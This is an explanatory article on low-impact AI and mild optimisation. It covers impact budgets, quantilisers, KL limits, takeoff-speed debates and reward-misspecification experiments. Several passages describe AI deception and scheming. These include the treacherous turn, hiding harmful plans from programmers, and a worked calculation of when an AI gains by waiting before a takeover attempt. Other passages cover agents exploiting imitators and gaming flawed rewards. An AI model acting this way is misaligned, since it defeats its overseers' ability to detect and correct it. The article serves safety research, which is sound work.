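Suppose the designers have set R = 10 under the penalty form. The agent knows the plans from the earlier example: doing nothing, the harmless plans A (0.4, 1) and B (0.6, 2), and the catastrophic plan C (1.0, 10). It chooses B, and the designers are happy with that. They have also calculated that the agent first chooses B at a budget of 5 and C at 20, so 10 looks safe, with a comfortable buffer.

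The agent then discovers plan E (1.0, 3), a quieter route to the same catastrophe as C. At R = 10, the plans score as follows:

| Plan | u | I | u − I/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 1.0 | 3 | 0.7 |

The agent switches from B to E. Its measured impact rises only from 2 to 3, so even designers who watched that number closely might not realise anything important had changed.

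The discovery also changes what the agent would do at other budgets:

| Plan | Budgets at which the agent chooses it before discovering E | Budgets after discovering E |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Below 2.5 | Below 2.5 |
| A | 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| B | 5 to 20 | None |
| C | Above 20 | None |
| E | – | Above 3.3 |

If only B is good enough for the designers, the buffer is gone, because no budget makes the agent choose B. The constraint form does a little better. With it, the agent still chooses B at budgets from 2 up to 3, but at a budget of 9, where it used to choose B, it now chooses E.

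Turner's buffer theorem still holds, since it covers a fixed list of plans. If every possible catastrophe had an impact of at least 10, E would have been ruled out, but 10 was only the lowest impact of any catastrophe found so far.

The designers could protect themselves by returning to a tiny budget every time they improve the agent, then raising it slowly. If they started at R = 1 and added 1 at a time, the agent would do nothing at 1 and 2, carry out A at 3, and carry out E at 4. They would be safe if they accepted A and stopped at 3. But they would have to know when the agent had become stronger, and an agent that learns while it works could discover E at any time.

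The agent may not need a new plan to change its behaviour, because its estimates of impact can change as it learns. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their religion and then sees private blasphemy as a low-impact act instead of a very high-impact one. If a revised model cut the measured impact of C from 10 to 3, the agent would choose C at R = 10, just as it chose E.

### How small gains can change the agent's choice

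The agent carries out only the highest-scoring plan, however narrow the lead, and doesn't split its effort between B and E. Suppose it had known about E from the start but had been unsure how well E would work. If E's expected utility were 0.69, E would score 0.39 and the agent would choose B. At 0.71, E would score 0.41 and the agent would switch entirely to E.

Longer searches can also have sudden effects. Suppose one plan in a million is a loophole, meaning a catastrophic plan like E that scores well and has a low measured impact. If the agent tries n plans at random, its chance of finding at least one loophole is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ:

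| Plans tried | Chance of finding a loophole |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | Nearly 100% |

The chance that an agent finds a loophole rises smoothly as it gets stronger, but each agent either finds one or doesn't. Designers who ran 20 separate tests of an agent that tries 10,000 plans would have an 82% chance of seeing no loophole. If they then gave the agent a hundred times as much computing power, it would probably find one on its first run.

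The agent might also find a loophole without an upgrade. If it tries 1,000 new plans a day and remembers the best, its chance of having found one is about 1% after ten days, 10% after a hundred and 63% after a thousand. Real agents don't search at random, so better judgement about where to look can replace a lot of computing power. If experience makes loopholes a hundred times more common among the plans the agent considers, 10,000 tries give it the same chance of finding one as a million did before.

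The change would look more gradual across many copies. If each copy made 100,000 tries, about one in ten would find a loophole. Designers could learn a lot from this in a simulation, where they can run thousands of copies and throw the results away. In the real world, the first copy to find a loophole might cause the catastrophe.

Long plans are sensitive to small gains for a different reason, because one mistake can ruin them. Suppose E has 20 steps, all of which must work, and a failed attempt has the same measured impact as a successful one but no utility. If the agent's reliability at each step is q, its chance of success is q²⁰, so at R = 10 the plan scores q²⁰ − 0.3:

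| Reliability per step | Chance that all 20 steps work | Score of E | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | −0.18 | B |
| 97% | 54% | 0.24 | B |
| 98% | 67% | 0.37 | B |
| 98.5% | 74% | 0.44 | E |
| 99% | 82% | 0.52 | E |

Between 98% and 98.5%, the agent's skill at each step hardly changes, but its behaviour switches from useful work to catastrophe. A modest new skill could have a larger effect. An agent with 90% reliability at each step might learn to notice a failed step and retry it once. If the second try is just as likely to work, its reliability rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the plan rises from 12% to 82%. This assumes the agent can repair its mistakes, which may not be true of a plan that depends on nobody noticing.

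### Why some researchers expect sudden changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave a general account of such reversals in *Context disaster*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. It concerns AI systems that are beneficial while weak and harmful once they become more capable. U measures how well a plan meets the AI's goal, and V measures how well it meets what people actually value, with zero set at the value to people of never running the AI. When the AI can find only a small set of plans, the one with the highest U has a V above zero, but when it can find a larger set, the one with the highest U has a V below zero. The AI's goal and its way of choosing are the same in both cases.

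One of Yudkowsky's two main reasons to expect this is that searching for the plan with the highest U also tends to find plans where U most overestimates V. A larger set of plans contains worse overestimates, such as the factory proxy's score of 1.0 for seizing the steelworks.

The other reason is deception, which Yudkowsky calls a treacherous turn. The AI already expects its long-term plan to be bad by human standards, while its programmers expect the plan to be good. The AI behaves well because it isn't yet strong enough to get its way.

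Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that is supposed to make people happy, and programmers who respond to each problem with a new penalty. At first the AI tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish. As it learns more, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalise this, so the AI behaves well until it gets slightly smarter and thinks of cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, and it considers inventing one that isn't on the list. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise it. Eventually the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit its goal against its will, and it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

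Yudkowsky expects this pattern when an AI searches for plans based on their results, there are too many similar plans for anyone to list, and the AI lacks a complete account of what people value. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, programmers can check every square and be sure that no move close to a banned one remains.

Each of the AI's bad ideas in this story comes only a little after the last, and the programmers get a warning almost every time. The warnings don't save them because their repairs cover only the plans they have already seen. An impact measure is supposed to avoid this by penalising a whole class of outcomes at once. But a gap in the measure could have the same effect as a drug missing from the list. Turner had to revise AUP several times as critics found such gaps.

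Christiano replied that sensible people were unlikely to build a system that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach looked doomed. He thought they would work on other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI systems would search a large space of options for the best plan. Their disagreement matters less for an agent with an impact budget, since both forms of the budget are defined by such a search.

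Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, suggests testing a safety proposal by imagining that the AI actually maximises whatever it is optimising. A proposal may fail because the AI finds a disastrous way to do its task that nobody considered, or a way around its restrictions. He thinks AI is still near the bottom of an S-shaped capability curve, so its capability could rise a lot very quickly.

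Garrabrant also worries that if the part of a system that proposes plans becomes much stronger than the part that checks them, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. An impact budget depends on this balance because the agent has to estimate the impact of plans as well as search for them. Suppose the estimator wrongly assigns a low impact to one catastrophic plan in a thousand. An agent that considers ten catastrophic plans has about a 1% chance of finding one the estimator misjudges, while an agent that considers 10,000 is almost certain to. A commenter on Garrabrant's post, adamShimi, saw no general reason to expect the parts to differ much in strength, especially if designers train them in the same way.

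Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a more drastic change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects some AI system to become good at applying its abilities far outside its training, until it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He also expects its good behaviour to break down at the same point. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people evolved hunger and sexual desire instead of an explicit wish for descendants, and they invented contraception when they became clever enough to understand the difference.

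Soares imagines a team that trains an AI system to follow instructions, to accept shutdown, and, as a lesson in low impact, to avoid strip-mining in the game Minecraft. This works in testing, but the restraints fail when the system's abilities increase sharply. He thinks many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think effectively, but nothing comparable steers a system towards the goals its designers want. A system that reasons well will also notice that low impact and shutdown get in the way of its other aims.

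In Soares's account, the agent fails because it stops caring about its impact, whereas the agent that chooses E still subtracts I/R from every plan's utility, as its designers intended. His argument is most relevant to designers who try to train low impact into an agent as a habit, and less relevant if they could somehow guarantee that it kept applying a fixed formula. Soares says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it. He accepts that human designers can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training, which natural selection couldn't do. He also concedes that most of the early evidence he expects is already available, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

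### Why others expect gradual change

Christiano expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody should build the worse version first. But he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

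*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) relies on a related assumption, that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. One reason it gives is that large jumps are rare in measures of technological progress generally. If this is right, researchers can test their safety methods as AI improves and catch mistaken assumptions that only show up at higher levels of capability. Their methods then only have to work for the next one or two steps up, rather than for an arbitrarily powerful AI, though the paper adds that researchers would still need foresight.

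Their assumption doesn't rule out very fast progress. If AI systems start doing AI research, research effort could grow enormously within a year, and capabilities with it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

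Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that smooth gains from computing power rule out large jumps. In *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), he says that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and without anyone giving them new training data. They did it by generating ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them indefinitely. He thought the AI systems available in January 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree, but that future ones would.

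Byrnes expected the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he was cynical about how well people would use the time. One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that keep one model safe should usually work on the next, and that a sharp left turn without any warning would be surprising. The kind of learning Byrnes describes is awkward for impact budgets even if it happens slowly, because designers may have no natural point at which to reconsider R.

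The two sides are partly measuring different things:

| Source | What might change | What it changes with |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The size of the world economy | Time |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | General AI capabilities | Computing power, research effort and data |
| Soares | Whether the AI's goals and restraints still hold | How far its abilities extend beyond its training |
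| Arbital | The value to people of the plan the AI chooses | The range of plans the AI can find |

Capabilities could therefore rise smoothly, as Shah and colleagues expect, while the value of the chosen plan suddenly collapses, as Yudkowsky fears. Both happen in the 20-step example. The agent's success rate in a test of similar 20-step tasks would climb from 54% to 67% to 74% without a jump, but its choice of plan changes abruptly.

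Soares and Christiano still disagree, because Soares thinks the abilities themselves will jump and Christiano mostly doesn't. Smooth progress would also help designers a great deal if they knew about E. They could calculate that the agent will prefer E once the chance of success passes 70%, see from tests that the chance is nearing 70%, and cut the budget below 3 in time. If they didn't know about E, they would learn from the same test results only that their agent was improving.

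### Whether weaker attempts would come first

An agent that judges its own chances accurately won't attempt E at R = 10 until it has a 70% chance of success, because until then B scores higher. Its first attempt will therefore probably succeed, so designers can't count on a failed attempt to reveal the danger while the agent is still weak. If its only alternative were doing nothing, it would attempt E at any chance above 30%, and designers would be more likely to see it fail. Good alternatives such as B delay the catastrophe, but they also make it less likely that designers will see a failed attempt before a successful one.

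An agent that overestimates itself would give more warning. If it believed its chance of success was 75% when it was actually 20%, it would usually fail, and its designers would see the failure. Improving its judgement would remove these visible failures before it removed the danger.

The agent chooses B because B is its best plan, so none of this involves deception. An agent has a reason to hold back deliberately only if it understands that its designers want something different, expects them to change its goal when they find out, and cares enough about later results to wait. In *Context disaster*, an AI that maximises smiles first learns to get them by tickling people. This gives the programmers a useful warning, but when they correct the AI, it also learns how they respond. When it later realises that heroin would produce more smiles, it hides this because it can predict what they would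 do.

The order in which an AI gains abilities therefore matters. If it can think of harmful plans before it can predict people's reactions, it will go through a period of making revealing mistakes. If it learns to predict reactions first, that period may never happen.

Even an AI that understands all this may not wait. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 30% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance later. If the AI has a probability s of surviving until then with its goal intact, waiting gives it an overall chance of 0.9s, so it waits only if s is above one third. An AI that expects its designers to replace it soon might therefore try early and fail, but it could wait if it expected its replacement to have the same goal. Turner's AUP agent has less reason to wait than most, because it doesn't plan past the end of its epoch and is penalized for gaining its designers' trust.

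If an AI might be holding back, its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe. Yudkowsky compares this to a deal in which a stranger is supposed to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday but could steal ten billion instead. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show whether the stranger is honest, because a con man would hand them over too.

The philosopher John Danaher found this alarming because it seems to mean that no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. *Context disaster* answers that the problem applies only to evidence from an AI's short-term outward behaviour. Researchers could instead monitor and permanently record the AI's thinking, and try to catch its first intention to hide something before it can hide that intention. Such a record would also help in the 20-step example, where E's score rises from 0.24 to 0.37 before the agent's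 behaviour changes.

Designers could also try to ensure that a warning comes first. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an AI whose goal leads it to press a shutdown button as soon as it can. The button is outside an inner sandbox but inside a stronger outer one. If the AI becomes able to escape the inner sandbox, it should do so and shut itself down before it can escape the outer one.

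This design depends on several conditions. Designers must anticipate every dangerous ability when they build the inner sandbox, and they must test an AI that can escape only the inner sandbox before they build one that can escape both. This requires that capabilities not make large, instantaneous jumps, because then there would be no "fair warning". The AI must also press the button immediately instead of waiting. People must then stop, though they might be tempted to continue with a stronger AI.

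## Limiting how hard the agent optimises instead of its impact

An agent with an impact budget still searches as hard as it can for the best plan the budget allows, and a stronger agent is better at finding gaps in the impact measure. Some researchers would rather limit the optimisation itself through mild optimisation, where an agent does well at its goal without seeking the most extreme plan it can find.

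Making an agent low-impact doesn't guarantee that it will optimise mildly. *Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes the example of an AI that has to paint one car pink. Ideally it would stop once its impact was fairly low, but it might keep searching through strange plans to reduce the twentieth decimal place of its impact. Turner at first suspected that low impact and mild optimisation were the same problem, but later changed his mind. He speculates that an AUP agent might ease off anyway, because thinking uses energy and so has an impact. But the agent would have to rewrite its own decision rule to do this, and Turner says he doesn't know how to reason about that case.

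### A budget in bits

A proposal on an online AI alignment forum counts impact in bits. Designers start with a baseline, which is a probability distribution over plans that they trust, such as the plans a careful factory manager might choose. If the agent makes no plan more than twice as likely as it is under the baseline, it has spent at most one bit. Each further bit doubles the limit, so with a budget of b bits,

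π(p) ≤ 2ᵇ × β(p) for every plan p,

where β(p) is the plan's probability under the baseline and π(p) is the probability that the agent chooses it. Ten bits allow a factor of 1,024. If the manager had a one-in-a-billion chance of seizing the country's steelworks, an agent with ten bits would have a chance of about one in a million at most. Nobody has to forecast what the plan would do to the world, because the limit applies to every plan equally.

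Bits can also measure optimisation power. *Measuring Optimization Power* ranks all possible outcomes by preference and calculates the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. The optimisation power is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction, so an outcome in the best millionth takes about 20 bits.

### Quantilisers

Suppose an agent can make a plan at most 100 times as likely as it is under the baseline. To maximise expected proxy utility, it should give the highest-scoring plan 100 times its baseline probability, then do the same for the next plan, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. It then chooses at random from the top 1% of the baseline.

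A quantiliser is an agent designed to limit how hard it optimises. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantiliser as an agent that ranks plans by expected proxy utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the baseline. Its budget is log₂(1/q) bits.

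Let H(p) ≥ 0 be the harm from plan p. The agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, however strong the agent is.

- If p is in the top fraction, π(p) = β(p)/q. Otherwise, π(p) = 0.
- So π(p) ≤ β(p)/q for every plan.
- Multiplying by H(p) and adding up over all plans gives Σ π(p)H(p) ≤ (1/q) × Σ β(p)H(p).

The left side is the agent's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the baseline's. A stronger agent may rank the plans more accurately, but it can't raise any plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

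This also limits jumps in behaviour. In the earlier example, an agent that discovered plan E, the quiet route to catastrophe, switched to it completely. Suppose E has a baseline probability of one in a million and q is 1%. When a quantiliser discovers that E scores highest, its probability of carrying out E rises from zero to 0.01%. If the designers then halve q, which doubles the budget factor, the probability rises to 0.02%.

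A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* thinks the most important result is Taylor's optimality theorem. If designers know nothing about the true loss from each plan except that the baseline's expected loss is bounded, they can't do better than a quantiliser. The commenter also describes a simpler approximation, sampling N plans from the baseline and taking the best one. A given plan's chance of appearing in the sample is at most N times its baseline probability, so this method has a similar bound.

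### What the bound assumes and costs

The baseline has to be safe enough that its risk is still acceptable after being multiplied by 1/q. With q = 1%, a catastrophe that has a one in a million chance under the baseline has a chance of up to one in 10,000. If its baseline chance is one in 100, the quantiliser may choose it every time. Designers therefore have to estimate how often very rare events happen under the baseline. *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to use a human teacher's behaviour as the baseline. Teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function, but they are unlikely to forget mistakes they often make themselves, so the failures they leave out should be rare in their own behaviour.

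The proof also requires that harm never be negative. *When to use quantilization* describes the original setting for quantilisers as one where whatever the designers left out of the goal can only make a plan worse. Suppose instead that half of the baseline's plans do 10 units of good and half do 10 units of harm. If good counts as negative harm, the average harm is zero, and so is the proof's limit on harm, which is a multiple of that average. But if the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantiliser with q = 50% chooses only from that half and does 10 units of harm. Designers therefore have to count harm without subtracting the benefits of other plans.

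Repeated choices can multiply the factor. Suppose the market crashes only if a trader dumps stock three days in a row, and a human trader has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of doing so each day. The human then has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash. A quantiliser that makes a new choice each day with q = 1% could raise the daily chance to 10%, which would make the chance of a crash one in 1,000, a million times the human's. If each day's harm depended only on that day's action, the total expected harm would still be at most 100 times the human's, so the danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of actions.

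Designers could avoid this by making the agent quantilise once over a three-day plan. The chance of a crash would then be at most one in 10 million. But the factor of 100 would apply once to the whole plan instead of once per day, and if the plan covered a year, the agent could hardly improve on the human trader's daily decisions.

The limit restricts good plans as much as bad ones. If a brilliant new paperclip design has a baseline probability of one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 1% chooses it at most once in 10,000 tries on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilising a generative model, such as a language model, is expensive and gains only a few bits of optimisation. Developers would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer. They could also start from the behaviour of very capable agents instead of ordinary people, but according to the post,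 this makes them more likely to sample an action from a misaligned or deceptive agent.

### Limiting the average instead

Developers who fine-tune language models often limit a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(p) × ln(π(p)/β(p))

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which the agent has changed a plan's probability, weighted by how often the agent chooses each plan. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If no plan becomes more than 500 times as likely, the KL divergence is at most ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. The reverse isn't true, because the average can be low even when one plan's probability has changed by a very large factor.

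Take a catastrophic plan with a baseline probability of one in a million. Suppose the agent raises this to one half and scales the other plans down to fill the remaining half. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.21 nats.

So a budget of about 6.2 nats is enough to turn a one-in-a-million catastrophe into a coin toss. If the designers instead capped every plan's factor at 500, the catastrophe would have a probability of at most 0.05%. The gap is large for smaller budgets too:

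| Chance the agent gives the catastrophe | KL divergence needed (nats) | Corresponding cap on every plan's factor | Highest chance under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.09 | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 2.9 | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 6.21 | 500 | 0.05% |
| 99% | 13.6 | 820,000 | 82% |

An agent won't necessarily use its whole budget on the catastrophe, since good alternatives may use less of it. Suppose the catastrophe has a utility of 1, harmless plans with a utility of 0.9 make up 1% of the baseline, and everything else has a utility of 0.5. With a budget of 6.21 nats, the agent does best by choosing the catastrophe about 23% of the time and the good harmless plans the rest of the time. The probability of catastrophe is then lower than 50%, but still hundreds of times higher than under the cap.

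A KL limit gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent's strength, but the guarantee is weak. To ensure that an agent limited to 6.21 nats has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, designers would need a baseline with a chance below about 10⁻²⁷². If they instead capped every ratio of the agent's probabilities to the baseline's at 500, a baseline chance of one in 50,000 would be enough. The KL limit is strong only when the baseline never does the forbidden thing, because the divergence is then infinite if the agent has any chance of doing it.

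Some other measures of distance from the baseline lack even this property. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 1% would allow the agent nearly a 1% chance of a takeover, even if the baseline never attempted one. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions that are best for the agent's goal become more likely than under the baseline. If the goal is wrong, these may be the actions the designers fear.

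### When the baseline is an imitation

Designers usually can't write down a trusted person's behaviour as a probability distribution, so they train a model to imitate it. Training keeps the person's behaviour close to the imitator's predictions, and the KL limit keeps the agent close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues point out that this doesn't keep the agent close to the person. Suppose the person never disables a safety alarm, but the imitator assigns this a 1% probability. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly uses none of its KL budget, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

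Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable way the person might behave and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. An agent can exploit this imitator as follows:

1. For any description that fits the person's past behaviour, there is a rival that matches it until some event E happens, then goes after nearly as much reward as possible.
2. If E has never happened, both descriptions have predicted the past equally well, so the data can't favour either.
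3. The rival is longer only by the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward function, the level of reward to aim for and the switch between behaviours. If this takes Δ extra bits, the rival has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
4. When E happens, the agent can adopt the rival's behaviour for good, at a total cost of about Δ bits.

If Δ is 20, for example, the switch uses about 14 nats. The agent uses them only once, whether it then goes on for a day or a century. It also doesn't have to cause E, because it can wait for something simple and new to happen.

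More training data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is about an idealised imitator that nobody could build, and it matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous and the agent is clever enough to work out how to get it. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model released without fine-tuning. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student and also served as the baseline. The agent's reward depended on how positive a separate model rated the student's replies. The researchers built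 the agent so that its divergence from the baseline over a whole conversation couldn't exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats. They had found an ordinary penalty hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it after discovering a good strategy or learned nothing when it was too heavy.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of it. The agent also changed its line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5, which the researchers used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

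Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly ignore remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. So the agent had probably moved more than 10 nats away from how real people behave, while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

Another test used longer conversations with the same total budget. This lowered the average divergence per word, but the proportion of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A small allowance per word can therefore add up to enough for a permanent change in behaviour. The only harm here was rudeness, and the experiment didn't test whether dangerous, reward-maximising plans are simple enough to require little divergence.

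Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three descriptions put the chance of disabling the alarm at 2%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action, so any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time.

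Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate the set of descriptions, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. The design also fixes only the imitation. If the person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something catastrophic, 6.2 nats may still be enough to raise that chance to 50%. Designers could reduce this risk by capping the factor by which the agent can make any action more likely than the pessimistic imitator does, because the same cap would then hold relative to the person.

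### When mistakes in the reward have heavy tails

A KL limit can also fail because of errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the agent's reward as the sum of true utility and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its frequency in the baseline's responses falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows.

An agent can then get a huge average reward with almost no divergence. Suppose the baseline's chance of a response with a reward of about t is 1/t³, and ordinary responses have a reward near zero. If the agent raises this chance to 10/t, its average reward goes up by 10, whatever t is. But the cost falls as t grows:

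| Reward for the extreme response | Baseline chance | Agent's chance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

If the baseline chance fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, each row would require about 10 nats, so the agent couldn't reduce that number by aiming for rarer responses.

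Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. If true utility isn't heavy-tailed, the agent's average utility then approaches the baseline's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The "catastrophe" is that the optimisation achieves nothing, though it needn't harm anyone. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the training process, and Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together.

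A similar result holds for an agent that picks at random from all responses above some reward, which is how a quantiliser works. With heavy-tailed errors and a high enough threshold, nearly all of these responses pass the threshold because of a large error, and their average utility is no better than the baseline's. The quantiliser's bound on harm still holds, but lowering q may make the quantiliser riskier without making it more useful.

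When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty can raise average utility without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors have light tails. For example, if a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but is very noisy about mediocre ones, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that it happens to overrate. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why harder optimisation has made answers worse in experiments with small reward models.

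Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one of them on 16,000 responses from a version of the Llama chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for strings with unusually high rewards and found some, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write them. An agent that wrote the best one 1% of the time would use over 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and they think future rewards could have heavy tails, as many real-world quantities do.

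Designers can rule out this failure by bounding the reward for each response, much as Armstrong and Levinstein bound utility. But a bound can distort the goal. If losses beyond a cap don't count, a stock-trading agent has no reason to stop a loss from growing far past the cap. Bounded rewards also don't fix the basic weakness of a KL limit, since the probability of the one-in-a-million plan rises to about one half even when utility lies between 0 and 1.

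### Guarantees for an agent of any strength

Several of these limits hold however well the agent searches, as an impact budget below the catastrophe floor does, but they rest on different assumptions:

| Limit | What it guarantees | What designers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Impact budget below the catastrophe floor | The agent never chooses a catastrophic plan | They know a safe lower bound on the floor, and the agent estimates impact correctly |
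| Quantiliser | Expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's | The baseline's expected harm is small, and the agent makes one choice over the whole plan |
| KL limit from a trusted policy | The agent never does what that policy never does | The policy gives the forbidden actions a probability of exactly zero |
| KL limit from a pessimistic imitator | The agent stays within the same KL limit of the person | The imitator's set of descriptions includes the true one, and people can answer requests for help |

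Turner's main objection to quantilisers is that if the agent is already powerful, a larger share of its possible plans could be catastrophic. The bound still holds when the agent gets better at searching or predicting, but extra resources can change how much harm the baseline itself does. Suppose imitating a factory manager has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe when the agent controls one factory, and a one-in-1,000 chance when it also controls the power grid. With q = 1%, the limit on the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe rises from 0.01% to 10%, although q and the imitated behaviour are the same.

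Designers would therefore have to re-estimate the baseline's risk whenever the agent gained new resources. This would be difficult if no factory manager had ever controlled a power grid. The imitator would have to predict what a manager would do in a new situation, where Cohen and colleagues expect imitators to be least reliable.

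## Experiments in which a flawed objective is optimised harder

In these experiments, researchers train an agent to maximise a flawed proxy reward, keeping that reward fixed as they optimise it harder. They separately measure the true reward, which reflects what they want. Apart from the tests of AUP agents, most of this work uses no impact measure, so it can show whether behaviour jumps but not whether an impact budget would have contained the jump.

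### Larger networks in traffic and epidemics

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: a road network, an epidemic, a patient with diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and varied the size of the agents' neural networks, in some cases by a factor of 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward. With five of the nine, they also earned less true reward, and with four of those five the drop came suddenly at a certain size.

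In one road network, the agent controls a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merge, which slightly slows the cars behind, while agents with larger ones stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. Average speed rises because cars already on the motorway greatly outnumber those trying to join it, but the average journey takes much longer because the stopped car never reaches its destination.

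An impact budget might not have prevented the agent from staying on the slip road. If the measure compared the agent with one that left its car parked, staying there would have almost no measured impact, and merging would have more. A budget might have helped more in the epidemic experiment, where the agent set social distancing rules and its reward ignored their political cost. Larger networks imposed strict rules before hospitals showed any strain, and an impact measure would probably count those rules as a large change in people's lives.

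Larger networks didn't always do harm. In Riverraid, one flawed reward encouraged the agent to survive without shooting, but larger networks flew more skilfully and scored more points in the ordinary game. With the diabetes patient, larger networks gave more insulin. The extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented, but the change wasn't abrupt.

Pan and colleagues also strengthened the agents in other ways:

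| What they increased | Setting | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Share of people tested for infection | Epidemic | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

They reported no abrupt transitions here, so the evidence for jumps comes only from the experiments that varied network size. They trained a separate agent at each size, so a sudden drop is a large difference between agents of neighbouring sizes.

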